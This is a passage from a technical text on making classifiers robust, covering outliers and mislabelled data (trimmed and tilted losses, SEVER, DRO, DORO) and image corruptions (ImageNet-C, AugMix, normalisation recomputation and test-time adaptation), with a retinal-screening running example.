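The methods described so far mainly deal with ordinary inputs that have wrong labels. An outlier's input can be wrong too, and a single outlier can ruin a simple classifier. Most remedies give less weight to examples that the model fits badly. The model also fits patients with a rare form of a disease badly, so a remedy for outliers can make the classifier worse for them.

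### How one example can ruin a linear classifier

Suppose a screening program reduces each eye photograph to one number x, a standardised measure of damage, and predicts disease when the score v × x is positive. The training set has 50 healthy eyes at x = −1 and 50 diseased eyes at x = 1. With any positive v, the program classifies all 100 correctly.

If we add one diseased eye whose measurement someone entered as −1,000, training with cross-entropy gives v = −0.003. The classifier gives the new example a score of 2.9 and classifies it correctly, but it gets all of the other 100 wrong.

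Each example pushes v with a strength equal to the slope of its loss with respect to the score, times x. For cross-entropy, the size of that slope never exceeds 1, but x has no limit. At v = 0, the ordinary examples together push v up with a strength of 50, and the mistyped one pushes it down with a strength of 500.

A bounded loss does not reliably solve this. Mean absolute error, without its factor of 2, never exceeds 1 on any example. Its average is lowest at a large positive v, where only the mistyped example is wrong. But training usually starts near v = 0, where the mistyped example pushes v down by 250 and the others together push it up by only 25. Gradient descent gets stuck at v = −0.004, again with 100 examples wrong.

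Limiting the features works better here. If x is clipped to between −3 and 3, training with cross-entropy gives v = 3.5, and the classifier labels the 100 ordinary examples correctly. Clipping is less useful when no single feature is extreme. With 10,000 features, an example that is off by only one unit on each is still 100 units away from where it should be.

### Influence and breakdown point

Statisticians measure the effect of one bad value by its influence, a concept that Frank Hampel introduced around 1970. Move a small share ε of the data to a point z, and compare the new estimate with the old one:

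influence of z = (new estimate − old estimate)/ε, as ε approaches 0

For the mean, the influence of a data point z is z minus the mean, which has no limit. For the median, the influence is limited because it depends only on which side of the median z lies. For a classifier that minimises an average loss, the influence is the negative gradient of the loss at z, multiplied by the inverse of the average loss's curvature. For a linear classifier, this gradient is the slope of the loss times the features, so a point with extreme features can have extreme influence even when the slope is limited.

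The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can make an estimate arbitrarily wrong. A single bad value can do this to the mean. The median withstands bad values in anything less than half the data, and a mean that leaves out the top and bottom 10% of values withstands up to 10%. Influence, by contrast, measures the effect of a small amount of contamination.

A high breakdown point protects an estimate from bad data, but it also makes the estimate insensitive to a real minority. For example, a town's median income stays the same if the poorest 40% of households lose all their income.

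### Trimmed and tilted losses

Trimming carries the idea of the trimmed mean over to training. If τ is the share of examples to ignore and m = (1 − τ)n, then

trimmed loss = (1/m) × [sum of the m smallest losses]

In practice, a program alternates between fitting the model and choosing the examples with the smallest losses, much like the small-loss rule in Co-teaching. But the outliers have already distorted the model that computes these losses. In the example above, the mistyped measurement has a loss of 0.05 and each ordinary example has a loss of 0.69, so trimming would discard ordinary examples. In *Sever*, Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues (2018) confirmed experimentally that outliers with a common pattern often have lower losses than the real data.

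Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, proposed a gradual alternative to trimming with one parameter, the tilt t:

tilted loss = (1/t) × ln( (1/n) × [e^(t × loss 1) + … + e^(t × loss n)] )

Each example's weight in training is proportional to e^(t × its loss). As t approaches 0, the tilted loss becomes the ordinary average. A negative tilt reduces the weight of examples with high losses and a positive tilt raises it. Here are the weights for four examples:

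| Loss | Weight at t = −1 | Weight at t = 0 | Weight at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 36.6% | 25% | 0.8% |
| 0.3 | 33.1% | 25% | 0.9% |
| 0.4 | 30.0% | 25% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 25% | 97.3% |

The tilted loss is 0.58 at t = −1, 1.48 at t = 0 and 3.64 at t = 1. Trimming the last example gives a loss of 0.30. A very strong negative tilt would go further than trimming and train almost entirely on the single easiest example.

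With cross-entropy, e^(−q × loss) equals p^q, where p is the probability of the recorded label. Minimising the tilted loss at t = −q therefore gives the same classifier as minimising generalised cross-entropy with parameter q, and a tilt of −1 is equivalent to mean absolute error. Negative tilting thus has the same weakness against extreme features as these losses.

Li and Beirami's group used a tilt of −2 to train a network on CIFAR-10 with noisy labels. At a noise rate of 40%, it reached 76.8% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for generalised cross-entropy and 71.9% for ordinary training. Training on only the correctly labelled examples gave 82.0%. At 20% noise, generalised cross-entropy was one percentage point more accurate than tilting. The label errors were random, and the group left deliberately planted errors to later work.

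*Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) shows that, on clean data, a negatively tilted loss underestimates the true average loss by at most the size of the tilt times an upper limit on the average squared loss. If that limit is finite and the tilt shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the total error shrinks at the same rate. A fixed tilt of −2 is much stronger, so it makes sense only if there are errors to suppress. The paper also proves limits on the harm from outliers and uses them to choose the tilt in simple regression problems.

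The sign of the tilt determines whether rare cases gain or lose influence. *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Yıldırım, Demir and Doğan, 2025) tested both signs on artificial data in which 10% of examples belonged to a rare class. With a tilt of −0.2, the classifier missed about half of that class but raised few false alarms. It found more of the class at 0.2, but also raised more false alarms.

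### Filtering by gradients

SEVER, the method of Diakonikolas and colleagues, looks for outliers in the gradients instead of the losses. To change a model much, a group of outliers must have large gradients that point in roughly the same direction. The method has five steps:

1. Train the model as usual.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each example and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most.
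4. Score each example by the square of its gradient's component in that direction.
5. If the total of the scores is above a threshold, draw a random number between zero and the highest score, remove every example that scores at least that much, and start again. Otherwise stop.

In the eye example, the mistyped measurement has the lowest loss but a gradient of 50, while each ordinary example has a gradient of −0.5, so their scores are 2,500 and 0.25. SEVER is certain to remove the mistyped example and has a one in 10,000 chance of removing the others as well. The next round of training gives a positive v.

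The guarantee covers an attacker who inspects the clean training set and replaces any share ε of it. It assumes that, for every possible setting of the model, the gradients of the good examples have a variance of at most σ² in every direction and an average within σ√ε of the population average. With probability at least 90%, SEVER then finds a model whose true average loss has a slope of at most a constant times σ√ε in any direction, apart from the tolerance of the training procedure. This limit does not grow with the number of parameters, although the number of examples needed does.

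If the loss is convex, a small slope means the average loss is close to its minimum. For a neural network, it means only that training has nearly converged, possibly to a poor solution.

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested SEVER on a spam filter trained on emails from the company Enron. They generated 1% of the training data with recent attacks designed to get past common outlier detectors. The filter's error rate was 3% without the attack. Under attack, it was 7.4% with SEVER and between 13.4% and 20.5% with other ways of removing outliers.

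The gradients of a rare group can look just like those of an attack. If a network mistakes proliferative retinopathy for a healthy eye, the gradients of those photographs are large and probably point in similar directions, so SEVER could remove all of those photographs. SEVER's guarantee would still hold if they made up less than a fraction ε of the data, because it concerns the average loss and not the loss on any group.

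### Giving more weight to high losses

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) was developed for the opposite problem, a model that does well on average and badly for some group. It chooses the model with the lowest loss in the worst case, where the worst case is taken over all distributions close to the training data. There are several definitions of "close". If no example may have more than 1/α times its usual weight, the worst case is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the worst-fitted share α of the data:

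CVaR = (1/(αn)) × [sum of the αn largest losses]

Any group that makes up at least a share α of the data has an average loss no higher than the CVaR. Lowering the CVaR therefore lowers this limit for every such group, even if nobody knows which patients belong to which group. A related method, χ²-DRO, also gives weight only to losses above a cut-off, but the weight grows with the loss's distance from it.

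Wrong labels cause high losses as well. Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs:

- 50 have wrong labels and a loss of 4.
- 50 show a rare form of the disease, with correct labels and a loss of 2.
- 900 are ordinary, with a loss of 0.2.

In ordinary training, the mislabelled photographs get 5% of the weight. With α = 10%, CVaR uses only the 100 photographs with the highest losses, and half of those are mislabelled. If 100 photographs were mislabelled, they would get all of the weight and the rare form would get none.

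Positive tilting has the same problem. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2023) relates it to both CVaR and DRO. Positive tilting amounts to finding the worst-case weighting of the examples, with a penalty on weights that are far from equal.

Changing the weights on training examples can also have no effect on the final model. *Contextures* (Zhai, 2025) gives a simple proof for linear regression with more parameters than examples. Gradient descent changes the parameters only by adding multiples of the training inputs, and exactly one such combination fits all the labels (if the inputs are linearly independent). Reweighting therefore changes only the path to that solution. Zhai proves similar results for very wide networks, provided that the example weights settle at positive values. Strong regularisation, early stopping or leaving out some examples avoids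 the problem, because each stops the model from fitting every example exactly.

### DORO

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) showed in *DORO* how badly outliers can affect DRO. They tested CVaR and χ²-DRO on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting which criminal defendants will reoffend within two years, with 5,049 training examples. Both methods were less accurate than ordinary training, and their test accuracy jumped up and down between epochs while the training loss fell steadily.

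To find out whether outliers were the cause of the instability, Zhai and colleagues trained an ordinary network, removed the 200 examples with the highest losses, and repeated this four more times. Both DRO methods were stable on the remaining 4,049 examples. This test alone is not conclusive, because some of the removed examples may have been hard but valid. In a more direct test, they flipped 20% of the remaining labels. Both methods became unstable again, while ordinary training was only slightly affected.

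Their remedy, DORO, trims the fraction ε of examples with the highest losses from each batch and applies DRO to the rest. In the example with 1,000 photographs, an ε of 5% removes the 50 mislabeled photographs. CVaR then uses the 95 photographs with the highest losses among the remaining 950, including all 50 with the rare form. An ε of 10% would remove the rare form as well. If the rare form had a loss of 5 instead of 2, even an ε of 5% would remove it and keep the mislabeled photographs.

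DORO comes with a guarantee for the worst-served group. If the smallest group makes up a share α of the clean data and the average squared loss is at most σ², the average loss on any group is no more than the larger of

3 × (the CVaR after trimming) and (3σ/α) × √(ε/(1 − ε))

The second term is often too large to be useful. Even without any training method, the average loss on a group of size α cannot exceed σ/√α. The guarantee improves on this bound only if ε is less than about one ninth of α.

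Zhai and colleagues tested DORO on COMPAS and two larger datasets. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces, and in CivilComments it is to recognise toxic online comments. The table gives accuracy in per cent, on average and for the worst of several overlapping groups:

| Method | COMPAS, average | COMPAS, worst | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst |
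|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.3 | 68.8 | 95.0 | 53.9 | 92.0 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.5 | 68.2 | 82.8 | 66.4 | 89.1 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.4 | 69.1 | 92.9 | 72.2 | 90.5 | 68.0 |
| χ²-DRO | 67.9 | 67.3 | 83.9 | 67.8 | 90.1 | 65.6 |
| χ²-DRO with DORO | 69.6 | 69.2 | 82.2 | 68.3 | 90.1 | 67.2 |

The clearest gain is for CVaR on CelebA, where DORO raised accuracy on the worst group by almost six points and recovered most of the lost average accuracy. It also made training steadier, reducing the standard deviation of average accuracy across epochs from 11.5 points to 4.0, though ordinary training had only 0.7. For χ²-DRO on the two larger datasets, the gains on the worst group are smaller than the uncertainty between runs.

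These results still depended on group labels. DORO does not use them in training, but Zhai and colleagues used them in the validation set to choose α, ε and the best epoch. When they instead selected the model by average accuracy, CVaR or DORO's own loss, the results were much worse.

The settings are hard to guess without such a validation set. On CelebA, the best ε was 0.5%, and larger values eventually lowered accuracy. The smallest group made up about 0.8% of the data, but DORO worked best with an α of 25%. Zhai and colleagues suspect that the true contamination is also about 0.5%. If so, that level is more than five times too high for the guarantee to be useful for a group that makes up 0.8% of the data.

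### Newer methods from 2025 and 2026

DORO's guarantee bounds the loss on every group given the CVaR after trimming, but no proof shows how close its algorithm gets to the lowest possible CVaR. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) points this out and presents an algorithm that provably gets close to the best model in reasonable time. It treats contamination of the training data and later distribution shift as separate problems.

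Their worst case does not give extra weight to high losses. Instead, the inputs may move by an average distance of up to ρ, while the labels stay the same. Moving an input by a distance d changes the score of a linear classifier by at most d times the length of its weight vector w. For two-class cross-entropy, the worst-case loss is therefore simply

average loss + ρ × length of w

An attacker can still distort an ordinary average over the training inputs, so the algorithm uses a robust estimate of the mean instead when it updates w.

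If an attacker replaces a fraction ε of the training set, the worst-case loss of the resulting model is within a constant times σ√ε‖w‖ of the optimum, where ‖w‖ is the length of the best weight vector and σ² is an upper bound on the variance of the clean inputs in any direction. Halving this bound therefore requires reducing ε to a quarter of its value. The theorem applies to linear models with a convex loss of bounded slope, and it requires no assumption about the labels. The number of training examples must grow roughly in proportion to the number of features divided by ε.

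Protecting against small average movements of the inputs avoids the conflict between ignoring errors and protecting rare groups, but only because it addresses a different kind of change. Such a movement can represent a new camera with slightly different colours, but not a clinic where a rare form of the disease is common, unless that form looks much like the usual one.

*Distributionally Robust Survival Models Under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, October 2026) extends DORO's approach to models that predict how long patients will survive. The standard Cox model compares each patient who dies with everyone still being followed at that time, so its loss does not split into one term per patient that could be sorted. The new method instead adjusts patients' weights gradually, using one set of updates to lower the weight of likely outliers and another to raise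 the weight of the worst-served patients among the rest. If the loss does split into separate terms, the method is the same as CVaR with DORO.

The main measure is the C-index, the share of patient pairs whose order of survival the model predicts correctly. Guessing gives 0.5. On METABRIC, a breast cancer dataset, the method's linear version reached 0.613 for the worst of four groups. A standard Cox model reached 0.501, a Cox model designed to resist outliers 0.562, and DRO without trimming 0.574. On FLC, a dataset that relates blood proteins to survival, the method scored 0.631 and the standard model 0.618, a difference well within the variation between runs. The method's predicted survival probabilities on FLC were less accurate than the standard model's.

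Kim and colleagues improved on the DORO experiments by using no group labels, even to choose the settings. They chose the model with the lowest loss on the worst-fitted 5% or 10% of the validation patients. But they made the outliers by reversing the predicted risks of the 2% or 5% of training patients at highest risk and generating new survival times from the reversed risks. Such errors usually have high losses, so they are the kind that trimming is most likely to find.

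### Telling an error from a rare valid case

An unusual but correctly labelled case of proliferative retinopathy can have the same loss as a healthy eye that a grader mislabelled. Any method that weights examples by their loss alone, as the robust losses do, then gives the two the same weight.

Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that a classifier often has to fit examples that look like outliers in order to be accurate. Many natural datasets have a long tail, meaning many rare types that each appear once or twice. The training procedure can't distinguish a single example of a rare type from an error. Feldman proved, in a simplified model, that each such example the classifier fails to fit raises its expected error by the expected frequency of a type that appears once in the training set.

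Suppose 10,000 training photographs include 500 rare types that appear once each, and each type affects about one in 10,000 future patients. Together, these types account for 5% of future patients. If a classifier fails to fit 300 of the 500 examples, its error rate rises by about three percentage points. Fitting an outlier that resembles nothing else, such as a black frame, does little harm because few future photographs will look like it. When rare cases and outliers can't be told apart, fitting both is therefore usually better.

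The argument holds only if fitting one example leaves the predictions for dissimilar inputs unchanged. A flexible network can often fit an example this way, but the linear classifier at the start of this section could not fit the mistyped measurement without misclassifying everyone else. Wrong labels also remain harmful, because the classifier learns the wrong answer for a rare type from a mislabelled example of it. Telling errors from rare cases requires information beyond the loss.

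**Group labels** let training ignore outliers within a group and still give more weight to a group that does badly as a whole. Li, Beirami and their colleagues do this with a negative tilt within each group and a positive tilt between groups. Suppose the four losses in the earlier table belong to a common class, and a rare class has two examples with losses of 1.8 and 2.2. A single tilt of 1 would give 89% of the weight to the example with a loss of 5. With a tilt of −1 within classes and 1 between them, that example gets 0.1%, and the two rare examples together get 67%.

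Li, Beirami and colleagues report that the two tilts did better than existing methods on data with both noisy labels and unbalanced classes. The recorded class can serve as the group label, but only if most examples recorded in that class belong to it. In the skin lesion experiments with symmetric noise, most photographs labelled "dermatofibroma" showed something else, so giving that class more weight would mostly increase the influence of mislabelled photographs.

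A second annotation is most useful for examples with high losses. Suppose 10,000 photographs include 900 wrong labels and 90 correctly labelled cases of proliferative disease, and all 990 have high losses. Only 9% of these 990 labels are correct. Regrading just these photographs takes 990 new grades instead of 10,000. A second grader who did not see the first labels might confirm 81 of the 90 correct labels and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so 64% of the 126 confirmed labels would be correct. This gain disappears if the second grader tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

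**A small clean set** can show whether a training example helps or harms the model. In 2018, Mengye Ren and co-workers proposed comparing each training example's gradient with the average gradient on a clean set. If the two point in opposite directions, learning from the example would make the model worse on the clean data, so the example gets no weight. In this section's first example, the mistyped measurement has a gradient of 50 and clean examples have gradients of −0.5, so the measurement would get no weight.

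Developers can also use a clean set to choose the tilt, α or ε by measuring accuracy on each group, as in the DORO experiments. But this protects only the kinds of cases in the set, and 400 photographs chosen at random from Krause and colleagues' data would include only three or four with proliferative disease. Specialists therefore need to add rare cases on purpose, for example from patients whose diagnosis was confirmed by a later examination.

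If a hospital has none of this information, clipping impossible measurements and keeping the other high-loss photographs in training is safer than deleting them. The hospital should spend its checking budget first on having those photographs graded a second time.

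## Preparing a classifier for corrupted inputs

Developers can prepare a classifier for corrupted inputs before release, by training it on more varied images, or during use, by adjusting the network to the images that arrive. The main drawback of training beforehand is the computing time it takes. Adjusting the network during use can recover more accuracy, but it can also ruin a working classifier within a few thousand images.

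### Why damaged images cause errors

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) reports that people recognise scenes in line drawings as quickly as in photographs, while image classifiers depend heavily on texture. Blur removes fine texture, and sensor noise covers it with a different texture. Fog lowers the contrast, and JPEG compression adds artefacts. An object's outline often survives all of these corruptions, so a person can still recognise the object.

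In *AugMix*, Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues (2019) tested this sensitivity by adding one wave pattern at a time to every CIFAR-10 test image. Broad waves did little harm to an ordinary network, but some fine ones raised its error rate above 80%.

### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

The standard test comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of damage to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images:

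- **Noise:** Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (from bit errors)
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 types of corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 corrupted copies of the validation set. Developers may not train on these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how well a classifier handles corruptions it has not seen before.

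Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each classifier with AlexNet, an early deep network:

corruption error = (sum of the classifier's error rates at the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same severities)

Here is the calculation for two corruptions, with invented error rates in per cent:

| Corruption and network | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
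| Gaussian noise, AlexNet | 70 | 82 | 92 | 97 | 99 | 440 |
| Gaussian noise, newer network | 42 | 55 | 74 | 86 | 95 | 352 |
| Brightness, AlexNet | 46 | 50 | 55 | 61 | 68 | 280 |
| Brightness, newer network | 26 | 28 | 31 | 35 | 40 | 160 |

The corruption errors are 352/440 = 80% and 160/280 = 57%, and their mean is 69%. The mean corruption error (mCE) averages the corruption errors for all 15 corruptions, and lower is better. The error rates in this example are invented, but they give the two corruption errors that Hendrycks and Dietterich published for ResNet-50, whose mCE was 76.7%. Its actual error rate on the corrupted images was about 61%, compared with 24% on the clean ones.

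A network can also lower its mCE by being better on clean images. A second score, the relative mCE, therefore compares only how much corruption increases each network's error. AlexNet's error rate on clean images is 43.5% and ResNet-50's is 23.9%. For Gaussian noise, the relative score in the example is (352 − 5 × 23.9)/(440 − 5 × 43.5), or 104%. ResNet-50 makes fewer errors than AlexNet under noise, but noise raises its error rate slightly more.

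The mCE weights every corruption equally, which rarely suits a particular use. For example, a hospital using a retinal camera would do better to look at the separate scores for blur, noise and brightness, since snow is irrelevant to its images.

### Training on one kind of damage

Adding the expected damage to the training images makes a classifier more robust to that damage, but often to little else. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier experiments in which training on one type of blur did not prepare a network for other blurs, and training on several types could slightly lower performance. Training with Gaussian noise makes a network more robust to Gaussian noise but less robust to fog and low contrast, according to *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020).

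In the AugMix experiments, adding random noise to patches of the training images lowered the corruption error for Gaussian noise from 79% to 67% but left the error for fog at 75%. A network apparently learns to ignore the specific distortion it has seen. Later methods therefore vary the distortions as much as possible.

### AugMix

AugMix blends several random distortions of the same image, in five steps:

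1. Build three chains of one to three random operations, such as rotating, shifting or reducing the number of colour levels, and apply each chain to the original image.
2. Draw three random weights that add up to one, say 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and average the three results with these weights.
3. Draw a random number m between 0 and 1, and blend m parts of the original with 1 − m parts of the average.
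4. Repeat the first three steps to get a second version.
5. Train on the original with cross-entropy, plus a penalty if the network's predictions for the original and the two versions differ.

Long chains of operations can make an image unrecognisable, but blending the result with the original keeps the two similar. The operations exclude noise, blur and anything else that overlaps with the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

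The penalty is a multiple of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the mean of the three predictions' divergences from their average, M. The divergence of a prediction p from M is the sum over classes of p × ln(p/M). For example, if the network gives an eye photograph a 20% chance of disease, and its two versions 30% and 70%, then M is 40%, the divergences are 0.09, 0.02 and 0.18, and the penalty before scaling is 0.10. The penalty is zero if all three predictions agree.

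AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 80.6% to 68.4% and its error on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%. (The starting mCE is higher than 76.7% because the training set-up was different, which alone can change scores by several points between papers.) Each part of the method reduced error on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same corruptions to CIFAR-10. The error rate was 26.9% with ordinary training, 17.0% with one random chain, 13.1% with blending and 11.2% with the penalty as well.

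AugMix also reduced the typical gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, from 23.0 to 8.5 percentage points across four networks on CIFAR-10-C.

The main drawback is the extra computation during training, because the network processes three versions of every image. The developer must also check that no operation changes the true class. Swapping colours can make one species of bird look like another, and reducing the number of colour levels could erase a microaneurysm.

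### DeepAugment and later augmentation

DeepAugment creates stranger distortions by altering a network that processes the image instead of altering the image directly. Hendrycks, Dorundo and their co-workers passed every training image through each of two networks that output images, one built for compression and one for sharpening. During each pass, they randomly changed the network's weights and internal signals, for example by setting some to zero or reversing their sign. The outputs look distorted but still show the same object. The classifier trains on the original images and both distorted copies, so the developer must run the whole training set through both networks in advance and store the results.

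DeepAugment lowered ResNet-50's mCE to 60.4%, and combining it with AugMix lowered the mCE to 53.6%. But on photographs of shopfronts, error rates roughly doubled when the test images came from France instead of North America, with or without augmentation.

Developers still use and extend these methods. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) adds artificial images in varied styles and combines them with simple random operations. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) tests classifiers on the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C and on 22 others, 12 of which take the depth of the scene into account. The wider test makes it harder for a method to score well just because it suits the original 15.

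### Large and varied pretraining data

Large collections of ordinary photographs include many bad ones, so pretraining on them can prepare a network for corrupted inputs. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) compared versions of ResNeXt-101, a larger network than ResNet-50. Trained on ImageNet alone, it had an mCE of 66.6%. Pretraining on 3.5 billion Instagram images lowered this to 51.7%, and to 45.7% in a larger version. A ResNeXt-101 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix reached a comparable 44.5% with a tiny fraction of the data.

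Few organisations can afford such pretraining, but anyone can download the finished models. Their scores on ImageNet-C are now high and hard to interpret, because web-scale training data already contain blur and compression artefacts (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025, *LAION-C*). Noise can still cause errors. *SwordBench* (2026) found that CLIP, a model trained on web images and their captions, noticeably loses accuracy from severity 3 under Gaussian noise and from severity 4 under shot noise. It left out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object, so no method could be expected to correct every error.

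### Recomputing normalisation statistics

Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep each internal signal on a standard scale by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. After training, both numbers are fixed at their values for the training data, which may not match the values for corrupted images.

Suppose a signal has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clear photographs, but a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in fog. If a foggy image produces a value of 5.5, normalizing it with the stored statistics from clear photographs gives (5.5 − 2)/1 = 3.5, an extreme value that later layers rarely received in training. Normalizing it with statistics from the foggy images gives (5.5 − 5)/0.5 = 1, because the value is only one standard deviation above the foggy average.

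A few images give only a rough estimate of the new mean, so Schneider and colleagues blend it with the stored one:

mean = N/(N + n) × stored mean + n/(N + n) × mean of the n new images

The variance gets the same treatment. N sets how much weight the stored values keep. With N = 16 and n = 8, the foggy value becomes 2.9, which is a partial correction. The method needs no labels, no retraining and almost no extra computation. The next table gives the mCE in per cent:

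| Training | Stored statistics | Batches of 8 images | At least 4,096 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 60.4 | 52.3 | 49.4 |
| ResNet-50, both | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 |
| ResNeXt-101, both | 44.5 | 40.7 | 38.0 |

Recomputing the statistics helped even after strong augmentation, and most of the gain came from the first 32 to 64 images. The success of such a simple correction suggests that the useful features are often still present in a corrupted image, but on the wrong scale.

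The method helps only when all the images in a batch have similar damage. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions together, the error rate fell only from 61.1% to 60.9%. The gain also disappeared for the networks pretrained on Instagram images, and the largest one got slightly worse. Vision transformers, a common modern design, usually have layer normalisation, which computes its statistics from each image separately and has no stored values to replace.

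The method can also do harm when the damage is mild. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) reproduced three methods, including this one, on CIFAR-10-C. All three did worse than the unadapted network under some mild changes in appearance.

### Adapting the network during use

Tent, by Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), goes a step further and continues to train the network on the images it is classifying. There are no labels, so it lowers the entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty:

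entropy = −[sum over all classes of p × ln p]

For the eye photograph with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the entropy is 0.83. For probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, it is 0.11. Confident predictions are more often right, so Wang and colleagues use confidence as a substitute for labels. For each batch of images, Tent does the following:

1. Compute the normalisation statistics from the batch.
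2. Classify the images and give out the answers.
3. Compute the average entropy of the predictions and its gradient.
4. Adjust the scale and shift that each normalisation layer applies after standardising its signals. These make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, and the rest stay fixed.

The adjusted network then classifies the next batch. On ImageNet-C, Tent's error rate was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recomputing only the statistics. The extra computation is one gradient per image. Tent also needs access to the network's internals, so it can't be used on a model that a company offers only as an online service. *Adapting in the Dark* (2026) describes alternatives for such models, including LAME, which requires no access to parameters or gradients.

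Tent can make a poor classifier worse. It makes the classifier more confident, which does not help if most of its confident answers are wrong. A network trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3% of photographed house numbers before Tent and 79.8% after.

### How adaptation collapses

Wang and colleagues tested Tent on shuffled batches with one corruption at a time. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, dropped these conditions one by one. At the highest severity, a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation classified 18.0% of images correctly without adaptation. Tent changed this to

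- 0.1% when images arrived one at a time, because one image says little about the mean and variance of the rest;
- 2.1% when they arrived class by class, because the statistics then describe the class as well as the damage;
- 2.3% when all 15 corruptions were mixed, because no single mean suits them all.

With 1,000 classes, guessing gives 0.1%.

Replacing batch normalisation removes the problem with the statistics, but Tent can still fail because the entropy it minimises is zero when the network gives every image the same class with complete certainty. Niu and colleagues observed this in a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which does not depend on the batch. A few images produced very large gradients, the predictions converged on one class, and the gradients then fell almost to zero, so the network kept predicting that class. On fog, accuracy dropped from 33.6% to 1.4%.

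Their remedy, SAR, skips images with an entropy above 0.4 × ln 1,000, or about 2.8, and looks for parameter values at which small changes hardly alter the entropy. If the average entropy becomes suspiciously low, SAR restores the original network. SAR took 115 seconds to process 50,000 images, about the same as Tent. MEMO adapts to altered copies of one image and then resets, so it cannot collapse over time, but it took more than 15 hours.

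The problem remained open after SAR. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on single images in random order at the highest severity of corruption. In one test, they restored the original network before each type of corruption. In the other, they ran the network through all 15 types in sequence, as a camera might encounter changing weather. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first row comes from Niu and colleagues, who used the same two kinds of network.

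| Method | ResNet-50, restored | ResNet-50, in sequence | Transformer, restored | Transformer, in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 30.6 | 30.6 | 29.9 | 29.9 |
| Tent | 24.1 | 1.3 | 51.0 | 47.9 |
| EATA | 38.2 | 27.3 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| SAR | 35.9 | 12.7 | 57.8 | 59.2 |
| ReCAP | 46.9 | 13.9 | 65.0 | 61.4 |
| OriTTA | 49.6 | 40.8 | 65.6 | 62.9 |

On the ResNet-50, every method except OriTTA, which Hwang's group designed, ended the sequence with lower accuracy than the unadapted network. On the transformer, even Tent helped a great deal. *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) also reports a gain for Tent on single images, from 38.9% to 49.2%. But when the images came class by class, EATA's accuracy in sequence on a transformer fell from 59.9% to 9.1%.

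One successful trial is weak evidence that a method is reliable, because the result can depend on the order of the test images. Hwang and colleagues repeated the ResNet-50 fog test 100 times with different image orders. ReCAP fell below 5% accuracy in 33 runs, and two other recent methods, SaTeen and DeYO, did so in 62 and 66. OriTTA never collapsed. Before any test images arrive, it uses the original network to compute a fixed target for each class, and it later learns only from images whose features are close to the target for their predicted class. It also keeps one example per predicted class and restores the original network if more than a quarter of these examples are assigned to the same class.

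Results are much better under less demanding conditions. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) lists average errors of 43.5% without adaptation, 20.7% with Tent and 13.9% with RMT over a sequence of 15 corruptions. RMT uses a slowly changing copy of the network as a teacher. Even under these conditions, Tent raised the error on brightness, the mildest corruption, from 9.3% to 12.2%.

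An eye clinic has nearly all the conditions that cause trouble. Patients come one at a time, most of their eyes are healthy, and image quality varies from one patient to the next. A fixed network trained with varied augmentation is the safer choice, together with a rule for refusing photographs too poor to grade. If a new camera changes every image in the same way, the clinic could recompute the normalisation statistics once, from about a hundred unlabelled photographs of a typical mix of patients. It could then check the result on graded photographs and freeze the network again.

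### Random damage and deliberate attacks

Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to corruption as the average accuracy over the kinds of damage that occur in practice, and robustness to attack as the accuracy under the most harmful change within a size limit.

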